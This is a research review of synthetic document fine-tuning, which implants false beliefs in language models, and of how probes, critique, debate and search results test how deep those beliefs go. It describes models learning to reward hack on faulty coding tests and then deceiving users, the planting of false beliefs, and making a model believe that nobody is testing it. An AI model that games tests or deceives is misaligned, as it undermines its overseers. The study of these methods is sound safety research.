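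For each claim, the author wrote 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely, and the negation of each. A truth probe then scored the statements. To build it, the author averaged the model's activations over known true statements (μ_T) and over known false ones (μ_F), and took the difference as a direction, w = μ_T − μ_F. A new statement with activations a gets the score

σ(wᵀa),

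where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A high score means that the activations resemble those for true statements. The table gives the average scores before and after training.

| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
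| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The score for the claim itself rose every time. In the 3B model, the scores for related statements rose too. In the 8B model, they clearly rose only for the mathematics claim and fell slightly for the other two. The 8B model seems to have learned those two claims without drawing the expected conclusions from them. But the 3B model's scores also changed for unrelated statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, so reasoning from the claim doesn't explain all of the changes in that model.

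The scores are only a rough measure of credence. If they were probabilities, the scores for a statement and its negation would add up to 1, but for the mathematics claim the 3B model's averages add up to 1.23 before training. Some of the related statements are also only weakly linked to the claim. For example, one statement for the dwarf planet is that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, and learning of the planet might hardly change a person's mind about that.

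The post also reports that training on false claims blurred the general distinction between true and false. In the 8B model, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after this training. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. A change of subject matter can therefore have a similar effect, so the falsity of the documents may not be what reduced the gap.

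### Whether the belief guides later training

If a model has absorbed a claim, the claim should also affect what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with a claim about reward hacking, or getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learn to reward hack often begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users. Earlier research had found that using a system prompt during training to tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable largely prevents this spread.

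Jose and Stastny tried to produce the same effect in advance with SDF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The SDF model expressed this view much more often than the unaltered model, including on downstream tasks and causal implications. They then trained the SDF model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat the tests.

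The belief did not reduce the model's misbehaviour. On a combined measure of misbehaviour from 0 to 1, the four runs that started from the SDF model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs that started from the unaltered model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When Jose and Stastny instead put the permission to cheat in the system prompt during training, misbehaviour stayed close to the level of models that never learned to cheat. In this case, text in the context kept misbehaviour low and training on about 200 million tokens of documents did not, although the prompt permitted cheating on the task at hand while the documents made a general claim.

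SDF did steer later learning when the documents introduced a new connection. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add an association more easily than it can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, but their result shows that a model can use an implanted claim in its answers while an older association still governs what it learns.

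## Testing whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument

Challenging an implanted claim distinguishes SDF models from prompted models, which tests of generality cannot do because both kinds of model apply the claim to related tasks. When Slocum and colleagues told models to doubt the claim, or had another model argue against it, the SDF models mostly kept it, while the prompted models often gave it up.

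A model may give up a claim because it returns to something it knew before, or because someone keeps objecting. Only a return to earlier knowledge shows that the older belief was still there, and a score alone does not show which happened.

### The instruction, the critique and the debate

The three main tests use the same open questions and judge as the Open-Ended Belief check, so a model's score without any challenge is the baseline.

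| Test | The challenge | SDF models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model reads that it was just fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught" | Belief falls slightly | Belief falls substantially |
| Critique | The model reads a text that agrees with the claim, has to say what is false in it, and then answers the question again | Usually miss the falsehood, except in egregious claims | Belief falls substantially |
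| Debate | Claude Sonnet 4 points out contradictions over four turns and tries to change the model's mind | Mostly keep the claim and often argue back | Often abandon the claim |

Critique substantially lowered the SDF models' belief in egregious claims but had much less effect on the more plausible classes. The results for subtle and before-cutoff claims are the most informative, because the SDF models kept believing falsehoods that the original training text contradicts. After-cutoff claims are less informative, because the unaltered model often accepts them anyway and a prompted model has no knowledge of the real event to return to.

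Slocum and colleagues also varied how much the instruction revealed. The mildest version only told the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering. A fuller one added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and the fullest added that fine-tuning had given it this belief. Belief in the SDF models fell slightly as the instruction revealed more. In the prompted models, even the mildest version lowered belief substantially. Truth probes also showed a larger drop under scrutiny in the prompted models than in the SDF models. Moving the instruction from the system prompt to the user's message made little difference, although it lowered belief in the prompted models slightly more when it came from the user.

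In the critique test, models in some cases found the falsehood more often when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves.

### The Kansas vote under challenge

The transcripts for the Kansas claim show the reasons for these scores. In the false story, voters approved the "Value the Unborn" amendment by 52 to 48 percent. The real amendment was called "Value Them Both", and 59 percent of voters rejected it.

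When instructed to answer from its actual beliefs, the SDF model replied that the amendment had passed "according to verified information" and repeated the margin and the six-week abortion ban from the false story. The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, used the real name, and added that it was correcting "the initial statement".

In the critique test, each model first gave the false result and was then told that a different model with some false beliefs had written that answer. The SDF model looked for the error elsewhere, in whether courts were still blocking the six-week ban, and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the result itself as the error and gave the real share of votes against the amendment.

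The debate began with a question about the vote, followed by three rounds of objections. Claude asked the SDF model how such a narrow vote could have changed the law so quickly. The model answered that high turnout in conservative rural counties had offset the suburbs, a detail from its training documents. When Claude pressed further, the model attributed the speed of the ban to a legal strategy that supporters had prepared in advance. The universe context doesn't mention this strategy. By the last round the model was praising Claude's "meticulous analysis", but it still treated the amendment's passage as a fact.

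The prompted model also defended the story at first and suggested that supporters had used moderate language to win over undecided voters. After the second round of objections, it wrote that it might have repeated a narrative that "doesn't entirely add up", but it still said the amendment had passed. After the third, it called its account problematic, apologised and promised to be more accurate. It never wrote that voters had rejected the amendment.

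### Recovering a belief and yielding to pressure

The prompted model's answers to the instruction and the critique are good evidence that it still had its old belief. They included the amendment's real name and the figure of 59 percent, neither of which appears in the false story, so these details almost certainly came from the model's weights. The system prompt had changed the model's answers but not its knowledge of the vote, and a short message was enough to bring that knowledge back into its answers.

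The debate shows that the prompted model did not hold the claim firmly, but it does not show that the model had a different belief underneath. The model's concessions contain no fact about the real vote, so a model that knew nothing about Kansas could have made them too. Language models also often give up correct answers when a user keeps insisting that they are wrong.

The implanted-belief rate partly hides this difference because it leaves out ambiguous answers. A reply like the prompted model's last one may be too vague to count, even though the model has stopped defending the claim. It would be more informative to report separately how often a model keeps the claim, how often it states the truth, and how often it backs down without stating the truth.

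The two Kansas debates also differed in difficulty. Claude suggested to the prompted model that the true outcome might have been different from what it claimed. Claude didn't suggest this to the SDF model, and mostly argued that a four-point margin was too thin a mandate for such a sweeping change. This argument is weak because a simple majority is enough to amend the Kansas constitution. Claude wrote its objections in response to each model's answers, so a poor defense could lead to a stronger attack.

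The SDF model's belief may have persisted because training replaced the true result in its weights, or the true result may still be there in a form that none of these challenges brought out. Slocum and colleagues conclude in their summary that SDF beliefs persist when the model reflects on them, and that prompting does not truly change a model's underlying beliefs. The Kansas transcripts support the claim about prompting more directly than the claim about SDF, because the old belief reappeared.

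### Contradictions with outside facts, and distractions

Claude's objections in the debate were mostly about tensions within the false story. In another test, Slocum and colleagues confronted the models with real-world facts that conflict with the implanted claim. The SDF models usually kept the claim and found a way to reconcile it with the facts, often by saying vaguely that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". Such arguments had much less effect than a detailed description of the real world, such as one in web search results.

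It is reasonable to try to reconcile a surprising fact with existing beliefs, and people do this with true beliefs too, but the quality of the reconciliation matters. Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar test on their prompt-conditioned SDF models. One model's prompt contained the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user mentioned Apple's beginnings in Cupertino in 1976, the model answered that people had been misled by a 2006 rebranding of the company's headquarters, an event it had invented. A model that can always invent such an explanation will score well on robustness.

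Some of the questions mention the truth only in passing. In one example, the prompt places New York City in the Himalayas, and the user notes that the city is on the Atlantic coast and asks for the best ferry routes. To maintain the false claim, the model has to contradict the user without being asked to. Ordinary SDF models did better on this test than prompt-conditioned models in every plausibility class.

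SDF might train only a reflex, so that certain keywords or a direct question trigger the false answer. People trying to get around a model's safety training often surround their request with unrelated, provocative remarks, which can weaken the effects of shallow fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues added 2, 3, 5 or 10 of these remarks to their questions, and the SDF models' belief did not fall. This is evidence against a simple reflex, but the prompts still contained a question about the claim, so the test doesn't show that the model has connected the claim to the rest of its knowledge.

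### More time to think

In all the tests so far, the challenge comes from outside. A model could also discover the falsehood by itself if it reasoned for long enough. To test this, Slocum and colleagues used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They chose six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, and increased the amount of reasoning in four ways:

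- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking.
- They described increasingly deep and rigorous kinds of analysis.
- They told the model to think for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off longer reasoning and preventing the model from ending shorter reasoning early.

In every case, they also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge conflicted with other things it knew. In all three classes, none of the four methods consistently reduced belief. Results were similar on Context Comparison.

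The model began on one side and ended on the other in at most 10 percent of its reasoning traces. These reversals usually went from false to true for egregious claims and from true to false for more plausible ones. In one trace about baking cakes, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still concluded that 450°F was best.

When the model thought for longer, it therefore mostly elaborated on the position it had started from. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their firm beliefs, but that later training might. They stopped the experiment at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that. Newer reasoning models can work productively for far longer, so the result may not apply to them. The experiment also covered only SDF models, so it doesn't compare training with prompting.

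### Larger models, and models that know about the method

The experiments on model size tested the same six claims in the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Scores on open questions were close to the maximum at every size. On multiple-choice questions and Context Comparison, belief rose with size, which Slocum and colleagues attribute to larger models' ability to generalise from less training data. They fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not accept plain documents.

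These results are only indirect evidence about robustness. The size experiments included Context Comparison, but not the critique or the debate. Slocum and colleagues had also refined their method on Llama 3 70B, which scored highest of the open models. Gemma and Qwen 3 without reasoning sometimes scored about 20 percent lower on the two harder checks.

A future model might resist implanted beliefs because it has read about SDF and suspects that someone has used it to alter its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested this using Wang and colleagues' published description of the method. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the description before implanting the claims, and put the description itself in the system prompt of another set that already held the claims. Neither step reduced belief, and knowing about the method would not by itself show which of a model's beliefs are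 false.

### Where trained beliefs give way

SDF does worst when a claim contradicts basic knowledge. Llama trained on the false law of gravity was as inconsistent as Claude 3.5 Haiku had been in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It used the false law in physics problems but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that states it. The model seems to retain both the false law and the correct one, and the kind of question influences which one it uses. A test with only one of these kinds of question would therefore suggest either a deep belief or none, depending on which kind it used.

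Smith and colleagues expect that how much a belief shifts with context depends mostly on its content, not on where it came from. SDF produced a stable belief about Kansas and an unstable one about gravity, which fits this view. But prompting produced an unstable belief in the same Kansas claim, which counts against it, so both the claim and the method evidently matter.

### Newer replications

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the two newer studies that reuse the tests do not show whether the results hold for the strongest models of 2026. Jose and Stastny again used Llama 3.3 70B, and the belief they implanted, about reward hacking, is closer to a value than to a fact about an election. After SDF, the model expressed this belief much more often than the unaltered model did under the adversarial instruction, self-critique and debate. But the belief did not reduce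 the model's misbehaviour after later training, so a belief may pass all three challenges and still have little influence on what the model learns next.

Sutradhar and Roger used a simpler challenge, mainly on Qwen3-8B. They put a false claim in the system prompt and asked the model what it knew about the claim and whether it was accurate. They then objected twice, first that reliable sources contradicted the claim and later that authoritative references stated the opposite. They ran four conversations with each model about each of 80 claims. The defend rate is the share of cases in which a model stands by a claim after a challenge.

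| Model, with the false claim in its prompt | Defend rate after two objections |
|---|---|
| Unaltered Qwen3-8B | 0.6% |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 47% |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF, then rewarded for using claims without citing the prompt | 55% |

Ordinary SDF models, with the claim in their weights, defended it more often than any of these. This order agrees with the earlier results, but the figure of 0.6 percent doesn't measure robustness alone. A conversation counts only if the model accepts the claim in its first answer and still asserts it at the end, so a model that never accepted the claim scores the same as one that accepted it and then gave way. The opening question also invites the model to say that the claim is inaccurate. Counting only conversations in which the model accepted the claim at first would measure robustness more directly.

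The objections also contain no evidence. In one transcript, the false claim is that Netflix was founded in Los Gatos in 1998, rather than in Scotts Valley in 1997. The user never mentions the real date or place, and the trained model says three times that the statement is accurate. It is reasonable for a model to hold its position when a user merely insists that it is wrong, and it should do the same when the claim is true.

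### Whether the challenge is just a competing instruction

One objection to the whole comparison is that a prompted model's answer may show only which of two instructions it follows, the one in the prompt to accept a claim or the one in the challenge to doubt it. An SDF model learned the claim in training, so its context contains no instruction to accept the claim that would conflict with the challenge.

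The objection depends on whether the implanting prompt was still in place during the challenge. If the experimenters had removed it, the "prompted" model would have been the unaltered model, and its return to the truth would not be evidence about prompted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues do not state outright that the prompt remained, and the transcript of the instruction test prints only the challenge as the system prompt. But the prompted model said it was correcting "the initial statement", which suggests that it could see an earlier text. The debate gives better evidence, because in its second answer the model credits the result to grassroots organising in rural counties, a detail from the false story that nobody had yet mentioned in the conversation. The implanting prompt was therefore very probably still there.

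The objection is strongest against the instruction test, in which the model is told to disregard what it was "taught". A prompted model can comply by ignoring one passage of its context. An SDF model cannot set aside its weights in the same way, so it has to work out which of its many beliefs is false. The wording is also inaccurate for the prompted model, which was never fine-tuned on the claim.

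Other results weaken the objection. Even the mildest instruction, which called only for scrutiny and mentioned neither fine-tuning nor any false belief, substantially lowered belief in the prompted models. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, all three models in the table had the claim in the prompt and faced the same objections, but their defend rates ranged from almost zero to 55 percent. The presence of two competing texts therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Training affects which text prevails, although it may do this by teaching the model to obey the tagged prompt more strictly. Sutradhar and Roger report that prompt-conditioned models sometimes treat the claim as an instruction rather than as something they know.

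Even if the objection is correct, the recovered details about the Kansas vote still show that the model already knew the result, because switching from one instruction to another could not have taught it that 59 percent of voters rejected an amendment. But the objection would undermine using the scores to measure how strongly a prompted model believed the claim before the challenge.

In a cleaner test, experimenters would keep the implanting prompt in place, report that they had done so, and give the prompted and fine-tuned models the same scripted arguments without telling either to disregard anything. They would also include true claims of similar obscurity, some in the prompt and some known only from pretraining. If prompted models gave up true and false claims from the prompt equally often, the test would be measuring obedience to the latest message. If they kept the true claims and gave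 up the false ones, the outcome would depend on their prior knowledge. In another version, the experimenters could delete the implanting prompt after the model's first answer, so that the claim remained only in the model's own words and the model had no standing instruction to obey when the arguments began.

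## Testing whether new evidence in the conversation overturns the belief

SDF models usually keep an implanted claim when someone argues against it, but they often give it up when given a detailed account of the truth. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of such an account with a simulated agent, a set-up in which a model can call tools as it works. They asked each SDF model an open question about its implanted claim and wrote the start of its answer so that the model appeared to have already run a web search. The search result contained the full description of the real world, and the implanted-belief rate fell substantially.

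Taken alone, this result suggests that the trained belief is shallow. But Slocum and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave the unaltered Llama model the same questions and search tool, but had the tool return the false description. The model then gave false answers much more often, even though it had learned the truth about most of the claims in pretraining. For most classes of claim, it gave the false answer about as often as the SDF model gave the true answer after reading the true description.

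Llama therefore changes its belief to match a detailed search result, whether the result is true or false and whether the earlier belief came from pretraining or SDF. If a belief counts as deep when the model holds it as firmly as a true one, the SDF beliefs do well on this test.

The reversed experiment also gives weak evidence that the SDF model no longer has its old belief underneath the new one. If it did, a true search result should have a larger effect than a false one, because it would agree with that old belief, but the two effects were similar in size. The evidence is weak because a full description from a web search may be persuasive enough to override any belief, firm or not. Starting with a single sentence from one web page and adding more until the model changed its answer would measure firmness better. A search result with a third version of events, such as that Kansas had postponed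 its vote, would test for the old belief more directly. If the true account moved the SDF model further than this invented one, the model would probably still have some trace of the old belief.

Neither experiment fully distinguishes a model that has changed its belief from one that is only reporting a search result. Users expect an agent that has just searched the web to answer from what it found, and the judge scores an answer the same way whether or not the answer cites the search.

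### Which sources move a model most

Slocum and colleagues also varied how they gave the model the description. It had the least effect in the system prompt and the most as a search result. When a user supplied it, the effect was in between and grew with the confidence and authority of the user's message. The model received the whole description each time, so differences in detail cannot explain these results. Even in the system prompt, the description changed the model's answers much more than an instruction to scrutinise its beliefs or an argument about contradictions did.

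The system prompt may have come last because it is a less credible source of facts. A search result looks like independent testimony, while a system prompt may show only what the company deploying the model wants it to say. Developers usually train models to follow the system prompt over a user's instructions, but a model can follow a source's instructions without believing its factual claims. Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation.

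In training, by contrast, the apparent sources of the documents hardly mattered, and even an explicit warning had little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In one version, the notice also listed the false parts. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised that they were false. Yet in training, the notices weakened belief only in egregious claims. A model can therefore discount a text it reads in a conversation, but it seems to make little use of this ability when it is trained on one.

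In the main experiments comparing prompting with SDF, the prompted models received the claim through the system prompt, the weakest of these channels. Choosing the most persuasive of 20 prompts partly makes up for this. But Slocum and colleagues did not run the critique and debate tests on a model that had found the claim in a search result, and such a model might have held on to the claim better.

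In a safety test, an evaluator who has trained a model to believe that nobody is testing it has to keep documents that show otherwise out of the test environment. Slocum and colleagues similarly warn that deployed agents trained with SDF may come across the truth while they work.

### A Bayesian account

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, offers a simple explanation of these results. It is easiest to apply to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a model gives to a claim. Log-odds are zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. When the model reads a text,

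new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(text if the claim is true) / P(text if the claim is false)].

The last term is the weight of the evidence. A text that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has zero weight and leaves the log-odds unchanged. On this account, SDF changes a model's starting log-odds, while text in the context adds evidence for or against the claim that lasts only until the conversation ends.

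The following table shows a hypothetical example in which the unaltered model gives a false claim a probability of 2 percent, SDF raises this to 95 percent, a detailed document shifts the log-odds by 4 units, and a very persuasive system prompt shifts them by 6.

| Situation | Log-odds | Probability of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | −3.89 | 2% |
| After a document that supports the claim | −3.89 + 4 = 0.11 | 53% |
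| With the persuasive system prompt instead | −3.89 + 6 = 2.11 | 89% |
| After the model dismisses that prompt | −3.89 | 2% |
| SDF model | 2.94 | 95% |
| After a document that contradicts the claim | 2.94 − 4 = −1.06 | 26% |

The document lowers the SDF model's probability by 69 percentage points and raises the unaltered model's by only 51, but it has the same weight in both directions. The changes differ because the two models start at different distances from the middle of the probability scale.

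This account can explain why a document changes the model's belief so much more than an argument does. In the debate about Kansas, Claude argued that such a narrow majority would hardly have brought such sweeping legal change. Someone could make this argument almost as easily if the amendment had passed, so it is weak evidence. If it were worth 1 unit, the SDF model's probability would fall only from 95 to 87 percent. A detailed report that voters rejected the amendment is stronger evidence, because it would be much less likely to exist if they had approved it. Self-scrutiny adds no evidence, because it relies on the same weights that produced the model's answer.

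The prompted model in the illustration is almost as confident as the SDF model, but its confidence depends entirely on one text. An instruction to be sceptical can make the model give that text less weight, even though the instruction contains no information about Kansas. Halving the weight lowers the log-odds to −0.89 and the probability to 29 percent. If the model gives the text no weight, the probability returns to 2 percent. The SDF model has no single passage to discount in this way.

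### Evidence that the effects add up

The account assumes that a model's starting point and its evidence simply add together. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a rule of this kind, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether various statements were something it would say, and measured how often it answered as a particular persona would, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Before the question came up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered in character. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards the persona. Their rule is

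log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains, so it works like a change in the starting point. The examples work like evidence, but each one adds less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the rule at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results. The rule also predicted how many examples the model needed before it was more likely than not to answer in character, with a correlation of 0.97.

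A model's answers can therefore change suddenly even though the evidence builds up gradually. Moving from −6 to −2 in log-odds raises a probability from 0.2 to 12 percent, and another 4 units raise it to 88 percent. A long context might seem to have no effect until shortly before the answers change. Firm opposing beliefs also take many examples to overcome. If α were 0.5, a model that started twice as far below zero would need four times as many examples to reach 50 percent.

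Bigelow and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and fitted the rule to averages over many prompts, so it may not predict a single conversation well. The rule held for steering only within a limited range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models. A more important limitation for the comparison with SDF is that they changed the starting point only by steering, not by fine-tuning. Their results are good evidence that context adds up in this way, but not that SDF merely changes the starting point.

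Slocum and colleagues' results give some indirect support for the part about SDF. The depth of an implanted belief rose with the probability that the unaltered model assigned to the false option, and an S-shaped curve fit this relationship fairly well. We would expect roughly this pattern if training added a similar amount to the log-odds of every claim.

### Beliefs formed entirely in the context

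A model could follow Bayes' rule in its answers without representing any probabilities internally. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for internal representations of probabilities in six open models. They used 40 artificial processes, each of which emits letters as it moves at random between a few hidden states. An observer who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state at any moment. Balcells and colleagues call these probabilities the belief state.

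The researchers gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters. The models' predictions improved quickly over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear function of the activations could recover the correct belief state with a peak R² (1 is perfect) between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. The fit was extremely poor when the researchers shuffled the belief states among positions in the sequence.

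Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the activations at the last ten positions with a different one. When they did this in the final third of a model's layers, its prediction of the next letter moved towards what the new belief state implied. Inserting a random one did not have this effect, so the models seem to use the belief state when making predictions. When they made a similar change in earlier layers, later layers often restored predictions that fitted the letters in the context.

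These results are evidence that a model can do more than repeat its context, since text alone can give it an internal estimate that it updates and uses. But the processes were artificial, and the researchers chose ones that models predict well. Unlike the false Kansas result, a string of arbitrary letters doesn't contradict anything the model learned in pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that context can create a belief where the model had none, but it doesn't show that context can replace an existing belief.

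### The same answer with different weight

For a single yes-or-no claim, log-odds express both what a model believes and how much evidence would change its mind, but many beliefs need a second number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, the prediction a model makes now, from its weight, the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. After k heads in n tosses of a coin of unknown bias, an ideal observer with no initial preference assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. This probability is 0.5 after either 1 head in 2 tosses or 20 heads in 40, but another head raises it to 0.60 in the first case and only to 0.51 in the second.

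Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion weights, 64 tosses either as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and calculated

weight = 16 × (effect of the old tosses on the estimate) / (effect of the new tosses).

An ideal observer would give the old tosses a weight of 64, whether it saw them as a record or a summary. The nine models gave the record a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In five of the six models that the researchers ran locally, when a record and a summary had produced almost the same estimate, the same new tosses moved one estimate between 1.6 and 2.5 times as far as the other.

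The wording of the question also mattered. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B the probability of heads and asked how many of the next 100 tosses would land heads, new tosses did not change its answer. When they instead asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, the model gave the same statement as much weight as 54 tosses. They also told the models how accurate the statement's source had been. An ideal observer would discount an unreliable source from the start and stop relying on it once the tosses contradicted it, but only one of the six models did both. The effect of authority in Slocum and colleagues' experiments may therefore not reflect a careful judgement of reliability.

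Li and colleagues propose that the models don't keep a count of the evidence for a belief, but reread the text each time to estimate how strong the belief should be. In three models that wrote out the counts before answering, the 64 tosses had the effect of between 58 and 67 tosses in both forms, which is much closer to the ideal. Models that reason before they answer may therefore weigh new evidence more sensibly than the Llama model that Slocum and colleagues tested. But such a model can reread a system prompt, whereas it can't reread the documents used in SDF because they are not in its context.

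New evidence can more easily overturn a belief that no text in the conversation supports. Li and colleagues used steering to write a different estimate into the activations at a few positions near the end of a record of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of the change remained in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 24 percent in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 42 percent of the effect of real tosses in both models. A neutral passage of the same length left the change in place, so the new evidence must have undone it. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief lasted about as well as one formed from real tosses.

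SDF beliefs may be less fragile. The altered weights act on every token, so SDF is more like steering applied throughout the conversation, and new evidence does not remove the effect of such steering. The SDF models' resistance in debate fits this comparison, but Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models.

### Where the account fails or remains untested

A system prompt supporting an egregious claim weakened the SDF model's belief in it, which is a problem for the view that the effects of prompting and SDF simply add up. This view could still hold if the prompt counted as evidence against the claim, since insisting on something absurd suggests an attempt to deceive. But researchers would have to estimate the text's weight separately and then predict its effect, because the account can fit any result if they decide after the experiment whether a text counted for or against a claim.

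The account also assigns each claim a single probability at any given time. This does not easily explain why the SDF model used the false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it in a critique. The model may hold two incompatible beliefs, which is at least as plausible as the explanation that the request for a critique was itself evidence against the text.

Training can also change how much weight a model gives to evidence without changing what it believes beforehand. Sutradhar and Roger chose a learning rate for prompt-conditioned SDF at which training raised belief in a false claim when the claim was in the tagged prompt, but left it unchanged when there was no tag. In Bayesian terms, the model had learned to treat a tagged statement as very strong evidence. At higher learning rates, training also made the model believe the claims without the tag, so it changed the model's prior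 beliefs too.

Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then giving both the same contrary evidence. A similar experiment could test whether SDF changes only a model's starting point. Researchers would give the unaltered model and the SDF model growing numbers of documents against a claim and plot the log-odds each model assigns to the claim. If SDF changes only the starting point, the two curves should stay the same distance apart. If the SDF model's curve is flatter, training has also made the model less responsive to evidence about that claim.

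## Reading the belief from the model's internal activations

A model's answer often doesn't show whether the model has changed its belief or is only reporting what a prompt or search result contains. Researchers therefore also examine the activations behind the answer, mainly with truth probes. If a model went along with an implanted claim without believing it, its activations for the claim might still resemble those for false statements.

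### How a truth probe works

When a model reads a statement, every layer computes a vector of activations for each token. In Llama 3.3 70B, this vector contains 8,192 numbers. A truth probe takes the vector a from one layer at one token and calculates

P(true) = σ(wᵀa + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in a, and b is a constant. Logistic regression finds the w and b that give values near 1 for known true statements and near 0 for known false ones. The language model stays unchanged. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far a lies along it.

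Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 statements made from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real things into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. A statement might describe a Colombian airline, offer the categories "company" and "plant", and end with one of them as the answer. It is true only if that answer is "company". The researchers read the activations at the last token of the answer, in layer 35 of the model's 80. Because they supplied the answer, the probe measures how the model represents it, whether or not the model would have chosen it.

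None of the 200 statements concerned an implanted claim. After checking that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements, Slocum and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims. They completed each question once with the false option and once with the true one. The implanted-belief rate on this test is the share of questions for which the probe classifies the false option as true and the true option as false.

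### Prompted and trained claims both register as true

The probe gave similar results for prompted models and SDF models. In both, it classified most of the implanted claims as true, except the most egregious ones, and classified the facts those claims replaced as false. So neither method had simply caused the probe to classify every statement about the subject as true.

This result fits poorly with the same paper's introduction, where Slocum and colleagues write that the model internally represents prompted beliefs differently from genuine knowledge, and so "knows" the claims are false. The standard probe shows no such difference in ordinary use. The difference appears when someone tells the model to doubt itself, and when researchers train a probe specifically to find implanted falsehoods.

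When Slocum and colleagues put the sceptical instruction from their robustness tests in the system prompt, the implanted-belief rate on the standard probe fell more in the prompted models than in the SDF models, as did the rate in the models' answers. One reading is that the prompt changed how the model represented the claim, but only while nothing in the context cast doubt on it. This is simpler than supposing that the prompted model had represented the claim as false all along, which the result doesn't show.

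The standard probe can also give a high reading for reasons other than belief. In the statements used to train the probe, the true answer is usually also the answer the model would give and the more probable continuation of the text, so the probe may have learned any of these properties. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies truth probes to models playing personas, lists among its limitations that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A persuasive system prompt and training on 40,000 documents both make the false answer more likely, so a probe that tracks likelihood would give high readings in both cases.

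Probes can also fail when the format of the text changes. Slocum and colleagues tested their probe on short conversations about the implanted claims, and its readings were more moderate than on multiple-choice questions. But the unaltered model's readings for the false claims were also high, so the probe probably worked poorly on conversations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a probe trained on plain statements transferred well to a chat format. It ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92 percent of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99 percent of the time in Qwen3 8B, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Researchers therefore have to check whether each probe still works when the format changes.

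### A probe trained to find the implanted falsehoods

The standard probe looks for what ordinary true statements have in common. An adversarial probe receives examples of implanted falsehoods during its training, with the label "false", and can use anything that sets them apart. Slocum and colleagues built theirs as follows, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to save computation:

1. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. For SDF, they trained a single model on all 40, with 40,000 documents for each claim and none of the usual web pages.
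2. They added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing.
3. They wrote true and false multiple-choice statements about all 60 subjects.
4. They trained a probe on the layer 15 activations for 59 subjects, with labels that followed the real world.
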